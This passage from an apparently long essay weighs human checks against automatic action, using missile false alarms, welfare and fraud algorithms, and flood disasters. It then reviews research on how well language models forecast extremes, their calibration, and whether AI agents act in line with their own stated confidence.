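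An AI agent has no career to protect, so it wouldn't ignore a good forecast for the reasons the water managers gave. But the people who deploy it do have careers to protect, and they can set its threshold to avoid mistakes that would embarrass them, just as a judge can before an election. If something goes wrong, they can also cite the system's recommendation in their defense, and that protection may be what Kentucky's judges found so useful about theirs.

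## Where did human checks prevent harm, and where did they cost lives?

Studies of how well overrides work on average, like those of judges and sales planners, seldom settle arguments about automatic action. People who want a human check usually cite a case where someone rightly distrusted a machine, while those who want faster action can cite one where the officials in charge were asleep. The cases differ in the system's confidence, who could stop it, and what happened while that person was deciding.

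### False missile warnings

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Oko showed one missile, then four more, and rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov was supposed to pass such a warning up the chain of command at once. He reported a false alarm instead, although he had only minutes to decide and no proof. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had picked up nothing. He later called his decision a 50-50 guess at best. No missiles arrived. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

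NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had already had three serious false alarms of its own. On 9 November 1979, a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. A memorandum to President Carter, which the National Security Archive has published, explains that they were designed to do this. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

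On 3 and 6 June 1980, NORAD's computers suddenly sent out counts of 200 or 2,000 incoming missiles. The numbers differed between command centres, which would not have happened in a real attack. Engineers traced the fault to a bad chip, according to a NORAD briefing in the National Security Archive. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some bomber crews had already run to their aircraft and started the engines. Afterwards, commanders decided to keep the bombers where they were until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in a warning or direct sensor data confirmed it.

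Disbelief was reasonable, based on some rough arithmetic. If the chance of a real attack is 1% a year and false alarms come once a year, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. NORAD's three alarms came within seven months, so the true figure was probably lower. Petrov's guess of 50-50 was arguably far too high, and Oko's "highest" reliability was not a calibrated probability.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

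In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers decide whether the county should investigate a call about possible neglect or abuse. Since August 2016, software has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later enter care or be the subject of another call. If the risk of entering care is high enough, the software labels an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

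For a time, a technical fault replaced some of the model's data about families with zeros, so some scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones in 11,802 referrals. Most of the errors were small. Of all the cases labelled mandatory, workers sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of those that should not have had the label.

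They did better when a score was too low. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Once social workers had visited the families, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others. So besides agreeing with the correct scores, which they couldn't see, the workers who chose the cases had picked out families who seemed to need help.

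It is less clear that the workers were detecting errors, because a worker who largely ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would produce much the same pattern. But the workers did give the score some weight. After the software arrived, the share of cases deserving the mandatory label that were investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions probably helped. The workers could still open the county's records, which correctly showed the missing facts, and they had learned to judge calls before the software existed. Nobody knows whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well. Even with the workers' checks, more than half of the wrongly labelled cases went to investigation, and correcting individual cases did not repair the fault.

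### A hospital pauses its alerts

When Covid-19 arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital was using the Epic sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases in the university's later test. Nurses reported too many alerts. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, the hospital paused the alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

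One likely explanation is that Covid can cause fever, fast breathing and other signs that resemble sepsis, so a model trained on earlier patients could easily have flagged Covid patients by mistake. But the researchers point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a ward is overwhelmed, and many of these patients were in danger.

This check applied to the whole alert system, so no nurse had to prove that a particular alert was wrong. A rise in complaints was enough to show that something had changed. The pause reduced the demands on nurses' attention, but it may also have delayed treatment for some people with sepsis. The study counted alerts and did not measure those delays, so it doesn't show whether the pause helped patients.

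### Debts and accusations without a reviewer

Two government schemes instead removed people from the decision. Both made inferences about the past rather than forecasts, but they show what can happen when software acts on a statistical guess as if it were a fact.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for welfare overpayments. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. For example, a student might earn nothing while claiming benefits for half the year, then stop claiming and earn $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging would make that $1,000 in every fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden $13,000 of income while on benefits, even though every report was true.

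Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, explains in The Conversation that averaging assumed steady earnings throughout the year, which many people on benefits don't have. The commission found in 2023 that the method was inaccurate and unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a $1.2 billion settlement followed.

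People received a debt with no probability they could question, and they had to disprove it, which might require payslips from years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme carried on. A tribunal could cancel the debt under review, but officials kept sending similar debts to other people. At the Michigan hospital, by contrast, repeated complaints led to a pause within weeks.

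Michigan's MiDAS system automatically decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and that an initial state review found 93% were wrong. The 93% rate applied to findings that no person had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. By early 2017, the state had confirmed that over 20,000 accusations were false, and it had not finished checking.

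The system also searched claims from the previous six years, so some people faced accusations about jobs they had left in 2007. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been added automatically. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the people who sued were entitled to compensation. A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in 2024, more than eight years after the accusations stopped.

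Even a very poor reviewer would have helped here. If 93 of every 100 accusations were false, a reviewer who decided by coin toss would have stopped about 46 false accusations and three or four real ones. The value of a check depends at least as much on how often the system is wrong as on the reviewer's skill.

Both governments could continue for years partly because their mistakes harmed other people. A company that acts on bad estimates loses its own money, as the property firm Zillow did when it overpaid for houses, so it has a reason to notice them.

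### Warnings in the Ahr valley

In the flood cases, forecasts predicted the danger, but people failed to act in time. On 14 July 2021, extreme rain fell on the hills around the river Ahr in western Germany. That afternoon the state environment agency forecast a water level well above the previous record of 3.7 metres. The district administration, which was responsible for ordering an evacuation, received several automated e-mails, according to *Flood disaster in Rhineland-Palatinate* (2021), which draws on reporting by the newspaper FAZ.

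Prosecutors initially thought officials should have used the forecasts to warn and evacuate people near the river by 8:30 p.m. Daily Sabah reported that evacuation orders and phone warnings came just after 11 p.m. The flood killed 134 people in the valley.

The e-mails arrived automatically, but nothing happened until somebody decided to act on them. A rule that ordered an evacuation once the forecast passed the old record would have given people several more hours. It still would not have saved everyone. Rhein and Kreibich, who studied prosecutors' files on the deaths, found that the water spread far beyond the area marked on the official map for an extreme flood. An automatic evacuation based on that map would have left out people in danger.

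Prosecutors closed their case against the head of the district in April 2024 because they had not found sufficient grounds for suspicion, according to The Local (2024). He had always denied the allegations. The decision to close the criminal case does not settle whether officials should have acted sooner, and German politicians still disagree about who was to blame.

### Four hours in Kerr County

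Early on 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed at least 117 people in Kerr County, Texas. The following sequence comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) and testimony reported in The Texas Tribune (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The National Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones around the town of Hunt |
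| About 3:00 | The river at Hunt reaches flood level |
| 3:39–3:43 | Forecasters call the county's emergency coordinator and sheriff's office, but cannot reach them |
| 3:57 | A caller from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, asks for evacuation |
| 4:03 | The Weather Service declares a flash flood emergency |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asks the county to send its own phone alert |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves the alert |
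| About 5:00 | The alert goes out, by the sheriff's account |
| 5:10 | The river at Hunt peaks at 37.5 feet |
| About 5:30 | The emergency coordinator, who was at home sick, wakes up |

*Kerr County officials waited 90 minutes to send emergency alert* (Rosenfeld, Kofsky and Romero, 2025) describes recordings in which a dispatcher tells the firefighter who requested an alert at 4:22 that a supervisor must approve it. The sheriff says the approval took one minute. The alert then waited another 40 minutes because two dispatchers were handling a rush of emergency calls. Rosenfeld and colleagues put the whole delay at 90 minutes. If the sheriff is right about the approval, software that sent the alert as soon as the sergeant agreed would have removed nearly all of the delay and kept the check.

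Even an instant alert at 4:22 would have come too late for many people. The more important delay was between 1:14 and 3:00. Forecasters had issued a warning, but Texas law let only local officials order an evacuation, and Kerr County's top elected official, emergency coordinator and sheriff were all asleep.

The forecasts and warnings also had flaws. The coordinator later testified that the alerts had mentioned one to three inches of rain, and possibly seven. A gauge near Hunt recorded more than ten, according to The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* (2026). The branch of the river where Camp Mystic stood had no gauge upstream of Hunt. The local weather office also rated every flash flood warning as at least "considerable", because warnings in the lowest category aren't sent to mobile phones. More people received warnings as a result, but the ratings were less useful for telling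 a dangerous night from an ordinary one.

### What the camp could have done

Camp Mystic's director was awake and monitoring the weather on the night of the flood, according to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). At about 1:45 a.m., he woke a son to help secure boats, but neither thought the cabins were at risk. At about 2:30, teenage counsellors broke the rule about staying in their cabins and ran to the office to report water coming in. The director and his son judged that it was running off the hill rather than rising from the river. They drove the counsellors back and told them to put down towels.

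Shortly before 3:00, a guard at the riverside gate radioed for help, and the director began moving the girls by car, a few cabins at a time. Nobody used the camp's loudspeakers to tell people to leave. The director and 27 campers and counsellors died. The committees concluded that everyone could have walked the short distance to higher ground between the 1:14 warning and about 3:00.

One defence of waiting is that people cannot evacuate for every warning. The Weather Service issues more than 4,000 flash flood warnings a year nationwide. The Kerr County Lead counts eight earlier warnings for this stretch of river since 2020, three of them in the six weeks before the flood. None of the eight was followed by deaths. The committees counted only June, July and August warnings that applied to the camp itself, and found two between October 2007 and July 2025.

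The disagreement hardly matters for this decision. Walking a few hundred children uphill in the rain deprives them of a night's sleep and carries a small risk of injury, while leaving them in place could lead to dozens of deaths. The probability that justifies moving them is therefore far below one in nine, and probably below one in a hundred. By the committees' count, a fixed rule that everyone walks uphill when a warning arrives would have disturbed two nights in 17 summers. Even between 2002 and 2007, when warnings were much more frequent, it would have disturbed three or four nights a summer.

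Downstream in Comfort, Texas, people did act in time. KSAT's *Comfort's decision to install sirens credited with saving lives* (2025) describes how the town's fire department set off flood sirens by pressing a button. The department had spent months training residents to respond, according to Euronews (2025), and nobody there died. An emergency coordinator in the same county had been awake since midnight with an "uneasy feeling", as a colleague put it. But the town also had daylight and news from upstream, because the flood wave arrived just before 10 a.m., almost seven hours after the river reached flood level at Hunt.

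A year later the river flooded again. Axios' *Sirens put to work as Texas Hill Country again slammed with floods* (2026) reports a private company's account that six of its new sirens went off when they detected high water and woke people at a campground. The company says the county's dispatchers learned of the alarms afterwards. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported two confirmed deaths across the region. The sirens may explain some of the lower death toll, but this storm was spread over several days and people remembered the last one. The sirens also responded to water that had already risen, which is easier to trust than a forecast.

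### Who knew, and who could act

The people whose checks prevented harm all had evidence that the system had not used. Petrov had ground radar, the hotline workers had county records, and the nurses had the patients in front of them. People had useful evidence in the failures too, but they usually lacked the power to act on it or a quick way to reach someone who could.

| Case | Who had the useful evidence | Who could change what happened |
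|---|---|---|
| Missile warning, 1983 | Petrov | Petrov, through his report to his superiors |
| Allegheny County | Hotline workers | The same workers, sometimes with a supervisor |
| Michigan hospital | Nurses | Hospital managers, who heard from the nurses |
| Robodebt | People with old payslips | Officials who kept the scheme running |
| MiDAS | The people it accused | Nobody, before the penalty |
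| Ahr valley | The state environment agency | The district administration |
| Camp Mystic | Counsellors with water in their cabins | The director, who sent them back |

The counsellors at Camp Mystic knew that water was coming into the building, which is the kind of local fact that defenders of human checks have in mind. One senior person acting as the only check can suppress such information as easily as software can. The camp would have been safer if any counsellor had been allowed to start an evacuation and stopping one had required the director's approval.

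The cases also differ in what happened if no one acted. While Petrov hesitated, no missiles were launched, and none needed to be if the warning was false. Acting on a false warning could have killed hundreds of millions of people, so the threshold for launching missiles is extremely high. In the floods, moving people uphill unnecessarily would have done little harm, and they could have gone back afterward. But the water kept rising while people hesitated, so Petrov's caution would have been dangerous in Kerr County.

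"Keep a human in the loop" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify what happens if the person does nothing. For a missile launch, a fine or a fraud accusation, the safe arrangement is to require a person's approval, whereas for a flood siren it is to sound the alarm unless a person stops it.

### What the famous cases leave out

Petrov's decision is weaker evidence that a person should always stand between a warning and an action than defenders of human control suggest when they treat it as proof, as they often do. No real nuclear missile attack has ever come, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had the same perfect record as one with excellent judgment. The false alarms show that warning systems fail, but not that people are good at telling a false warning from a real one.

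We also don't know what Petrov prevented. He could not launch missiles, and his superiors would have had a chance to notice that radar showed nothing. Russia's mission to the United Nations later said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. According to Time, U.S. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter after the 1980 alarms that nobody would take an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data. Both governments had reason to sound reassuring. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that a glitch might cause a false warning during a real crisis, when leaders with a few minutes to decide would be more likely to believe it. That risk is a good argument against automating a launch, whether or not Petrov prevented a war.

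The details of these stories can be unreliable. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* tells how a phone call about the 1979 alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes that Brzezinski's military assistant took at the time have since raised doubts about whether Brzezinski got that 3 a.m. call. He may have mixed up two alarms.

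The larger problem is how these cases became famous. The public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s, after his former commander described the incident. People remember hesitation as wisdom if it turns out well, but otherwise they call it negligence and seldom count it as a human check. *Texas Rangers pursuing Camp Mystic criminal investigation* (DeGuzman, 2026) reported that state police were still investigating the camp's leaders in September 2026. If Petrov counts as evidence for human checks, the 75 minutes between the flood warning and the counsellors being sent back to their cabins should count as evidence against them.

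Selection bias also affects the case against automation. Robodebt and MiDAS are famous because they failed on a huge scale, whereas bank software can block thousands of stolen cards without anyone reporting it. The Allegheny and bail studies are more useful because they counted ordinary cases as well as memorable ones. Their results differ, which makes sense because the Allegheny study compared people's decisions with scores that a fault had made wrong, while the bail study used scores that mostly worked.

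The ordinary harms of checking, such as delayed payments, rarely become well known. After MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment agency faced a wave of suspected fraud during the pandemic and held back payments while it investigated. By December 2022 it had about 800,000 open investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to an audit that Michigan Capitol Confidential describes. Many of those claims were probably fraudulent, but the rest came from people who had lost their jobs and were waiting for someone to review their case.

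## How reliable are AI forecasts where the stakes are highest?

A human check adds less if AI forecasts are already good in emergencies. The tests in which AI systems roughly match superforecasters don't show whether they are, because those tests average over many ordinary questions. In one large test that scored forecasts of extreme outcomes, more capable language models often did worse than less capable ones.

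### Growth that suddenly stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as cases in an epidemic. They asked almost 30 language models for five numbers, called quantiles, instead of one probability. To forecast measles cases in 20 weeks, for example, a model gives a number that the true count has a 10% chance of falling below, then does the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Together, the quantiles describe the range of possible outcomes, including the unlikely high ones, known as the upper tail.

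The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible yes-or-no question about the number (will there be more than 100 cases? more than 101?). Lower scores are better, and there is no upper limit. They compared each model's accuracy with its capability, measured by an index of results on standard AI benchmarks. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecasts better, and −1 that it always forecasts worse.

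Some of the forecasts concerned Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires. The researchers let AI players start a game, paused it, and gave each language model a written report on the state of the world. The model then forecast quantities such as a country's treasury, territory and population. The games were new, so no model could have memorised the results. More capable models tended to be more accurate at the shortest horizon (correlation +0.67) but less accurate at the longest (−0.42). The 95% confidence interval for the longest horizon, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero.

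More capable models did worse only on quantities that often fall. A country's treasury, for instance, dropped more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. More capable models still tended to do better at forecasting the number of technologies a country has, which can't fall. The errors came mainly from the high figure, the 90% quantile. More capable models detected growth and raised this figure to follow it, so it was much too high when growth stopped. Capability made little difference to the accuracy of the low figure.

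To help isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public-health intervention brings them down. The models received 60 unlabelled numbers from the rising phase and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The correlation was −0.62. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar crash, it was +0.61, so a crash alone doesn't produce the effect. Extending a straight line too far produces a smaller error than extending exponential growth too far. A series that starts at 100 and gains 10 a day reaches 2,200 after 210 days, while one that grows 5% a day reaches about 2.8 million.

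Models differ in many ways besides capability, so the researchers also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Greater size made the forecasts worse, and so did post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the crashing series for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger one.

### Does it help to know what the numbers are?

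The same pattern appeared in real data when the researchers gave the models only unlabelled numbers. In a further experiment, they also told the models what the numbers measured.

| Series | Correlation, unlabelled | Effect of naming the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | Rose by 0.24, still negative |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | Became positive, at +0.39 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from 2005 | −0.67 | Rose by 0.86, past zero |
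| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | None |
| Measles in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | Rose by 0.36 |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data knowing that the trends had broken, so these results can't show how often models fail this way in use. The measles data are better evidence because they include all 1,339 usable state seasons between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. More capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse by 12 weeks. The researchers found no such reversal for influenza, which grows less explosively.

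However, measles cases rise and then fall every season, and anyone who knew the numbers were measles cases would expect that. A health agency would normally tell its forecasting system what the numbers represented. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08, which is close to no relationship. The effect is therefore probably much weaker in ordinary use than the headline correlations suggest, although an agency that paid for a more capable model would still have seen no benefit.

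The forecasting errors on hyperinflation are harder to dismiss, because the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about these episodes. When Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them. Its forecasts still followed the trend, and the median was about seven million times too high. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them.

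The models in these experiments also worked only from the numbers or the report they received. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are most useful when news changes the outlook before the change shows up in the data. For example, an agent that read about a new lockdown could predict that cases would fall while they were still rising.

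### Why yes-or-no scores miss the problem

Suppose there are 100 measles cases this week, and two models forecast the count in 20 weeks. Both give a 20% chance of more than 1,000 cases, but the first model's 90% quantile is 2,000 and the second's is 200,000. The actual count turns out to be 300. Both models get the same Brier score, 0.04, for their forecasts of whether there would be more than 1,000 cases. The usual penalty for a 90% quantile that turns out too high is a tenth of the excess, which is 170 for the first model and 19,970 for the second.

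This happened in the game, where more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds (correlation +0.45). When Merrill and colleagues converted the five-number forecasts into yes-or-no answers, more capable models still seemed to do better, although they seemed to do worse when the same outputs were graded with the full score. ForecastBench scores only yes-or-no forecasts, so a model with this problem could still rank high on it.

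Whether an agent's decisions suffer depends on how it uses the forecast. A rule that starts a vaccination campaign when the chance of more than 1,000 cases passes 15% would lead to the same decision with either model. A hospital that ordered enough supplies to cover the 90% quantile would waste an enormous amount of money with the second model. Ordering too much is still less dangerous than running short. In severe measles seasons, the higher figures from capable models were closer to the real peaks, and these models did worse on average because mild seasons are more common. The claim in the paper's subtitle that capable models forecast worse "when it matters most" is therefore slightly overstated for a hospital that mainly fears running out of beds.

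### Overconfidence and how to correct it

On yes-or-no questions, language models tend to state probabilities too close to 0 or 100%. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, stated probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found errors of 15 to 22 points for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, depending on the set of questions.

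Liu and colleagues trace part of the overconfidence to double counting. If five news sites repeat one agency's report that a minister will resign, a model may treat them as five independent pieces of evidence. Their method discards overlapping evidence before combining the rest. An agent that searches the web before acting would need a similar step, because repeated reports could otherwise raise its confidence without adding information.

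A simpler fix is to adjust the probabilities afterwards to match past results. Platt scaling does this with a smooth curve, and isotonic regression with a series of steps. Each method cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 10 points to between 3 and 4. But both apply the same correction to every 90% forecast, whether the question is about an election or a product launch.

Dai and colleagues built the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model that reads the question as well as the stated probability. It outputs a curve showing how likely each possible probability is. The curve's average becomes the corrected forecast, and its width indicates how uncertain that forecast is. Two curves that both average 60% therefore give the same forecast, but the wider one indicates more uncertainty. The researchers trained the calibrator on actual outcomes and on human forecasts, including how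 much people disagreed. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, slightly better than the 0.129 from the simpler methods.

The bigger difference came when conditions changed. The researchers took corrections learned from Metaculus and Polymarket questions and applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Calibration error, original platforms | Calibration error, Kalshi |
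|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Platt scaling | 7.9 points | 14.8 points |
| Isotonic regression | 4.0 points | 14.1 points |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 4.6 points | 5.9 points |

On Kalshi, both standard corrections made the forecasts worse. An operator who had tested the corrections only on the original platforms would have had good reason to trust them. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions among the field's main unsolved problems. They also cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so for some numerical forecasts the best fix may be a different kind of model.

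The new calibrator performed much better when moved from one prediction platform to another, but that change is mild compared with a financial crisis or a new disease. The researchers also excluded weather, sports and cryptocurrency because they are hard to model. The human crowd's Brier score was 0.061, much better than that of any corrected model, although this may overstate the crowd's accuracy if its average includes market prices from shortly before the answer was known.

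The calibration error is an average over all the forecasts, so it doesn't show whether events with a corrected forecast of 1% happen 1% of the time, which matters for a plant that acts on low probabilities. The width of the calibrator's curve may be more useful there, because it predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did. An agent could use it to decide when to pass a case to someone else.

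### Forecasting AI itself

Alexander calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that AI-assisted work has since solved other Millennium Prize problems. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's accusations about how OpenAI came to the result, but that dispute is about credit.

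A single miss at 5% proves little, and the longer record is more informative. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers and Todd's own forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) gives the view of a panel of 339 experts.

| Forecasters | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | When will AI solve a problem of this kind? | Median about 2054 |
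| Expert panel, 2025 | Will AI solve one, or substantially help, by 2040? | 60% |
| Todd | Will AI solve one by December 2027? | 7% |
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | Will AI solve one this year? | 5% |

Spread evenly over 15 years, the panel's 60% is about 6% a year, so the forecasters of summer 2026 had barely changed the estimate. Todd lists other forecasts that missed in the same direction. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

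Todd attributes part of the error to often forecasting a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and a year later nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Language models made the opposite mistake with the epidemic data, predicting that growth would continue after it had stopped. Telling a forecaster to trust exponential trends less would therefore improve the epidemic forecasts but make the AI forecasts worse.

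*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, made numerical predictions for 2025 that proved too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and revised this to roughly 75% in July. Yet in November, when new estimates suggested that AI was speeding up its own development, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration "very unexpected". Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such trends come from benchmarks. Naam calculates that extrapolating them gives task lengths 33 times longer than AI can reliably manage in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than it can at Google.

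Forecasts about the economy held up better. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that people who predicted AI's technical progress well by extending trends were much less accurate about politics and culture. A good record in one of these areas is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the others.

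An agent set to act only when the forecast probability reached 10% would have done nothing on the 5% forecast, and it would have had no set of similar events to check that forecast against.

### Record heat

AI weather models show that machine forecasts of extremes don't have to be bad. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the main European forecasting system. The European system simulates atmospheric physics many times from slightly different starting points, while the AI models learn from past weather. Both produce many possible outcomes. The test covered temperatures over land in 2022, forecast up to five days ahead. A temperature counted as a record if it was higher than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

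| | Physical model | Physical model, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every simulated outcome | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Actual records for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | 0.97 |

A perfectly calibrated model would score 1 in the bottom row. The physical model forecast too few records, and after a standard statistical correction it forecast too many. Both AI models scored close to 1. For forecasts made three days ahead, their Brier scores for records were also 21% and 24% better than the uncorrected physical model's.

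Another 2026 study, by Zhang and colleagues, found that AI models underestimate record heat. Wessel and colleagues reply that the study mainly tested models that give a single temperature. Developers train such models to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average. If there is an even chance of 30°C and a record 40°C, the best single answer by that measure is 35°C, so the model never predicts the record. The reply is convincing, so an agent deciding whether to open cooling centres should use a model that gives a range of outcomes.

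These models may do so well because they have dense data and fast feedback. They learn from decades of temperatures across the globe, and a heatwave that is new to one town often resembles one that happened somewhere else. Each forecast can also be checked within days. A record by this definition is a temperature above those on roughly 1,200 earlier days, so it is rare in any one place, but researchers can count records in thousands of places. Neighbouring places share heatwaves, so the count overstates the amount of evidence, but there is still far more than 12 hyperinflations provide. The training method may also matter. WeatherNext2's developers trained it on CRPS, the same score that revealed the language models' errors, although WeatherGen was trained differently and was also well calibrated.

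The study covers only record heat in a single year, and an unusually mild January night can count as record heat. A dam operator depends on forecasts of extreme rain, and would need to see the same test done for rain over the dam's river before letting an AI agent move the gate automatically based on a forecast.

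## Do AI agents act in line with their own probabilities?

Even a very good rain forecast protects the town only if whatever controls the gate uses it properly. When ordinary software compares the forecast with a threshold, the number determines the action. But an agent that makes the choice itself can state a 40% chance of flooding and still leave the gate shut, because a language model produces the probability and the action as separate outputs, and nothing forces them to match. The agent might ignore its own probability, or it might use it but require the same level of confidence whether a mistake would cost a hundred dollars or kill a hundred people.

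### Answering when silence would pay

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models become more cautious as the penalty for mistakes rises. In its test, RiskEval, a model can answer a question or abstain. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses the number of points stated in the prompt, and abstaining scores zero.

If the model's confidence is c and the penalty is λ, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ on average. This is above zero when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so the chemical plant's threshold rule applies here too. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100.

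The models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100. Their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's confidence averaged 51% when the penalty was 10 or more, so it should have abstained on most of the questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer. GPT-5-nano's average score on the same exam, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169.

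Despite these gains, all ten models still scored lower with the rule imposed than the zero they would have scored by declining every question. An outside rule can make an agent act consistently with its probabilities, but it can't correct them. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, still lost points because its confidence averaged 89%, far above its accuracy, so the rule let through many wrong answers.

### A page full of numbers

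A better model might know the answers to exam questions, so *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) used questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share will close higher ten trading days from now. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, played an assistant to a financial analyst. They could give the client a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal, an independent researcher, counted declining as the correct choice and called giving a probability "commitment".

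| What the models saw | How often they committed |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for something else | 3.5% |

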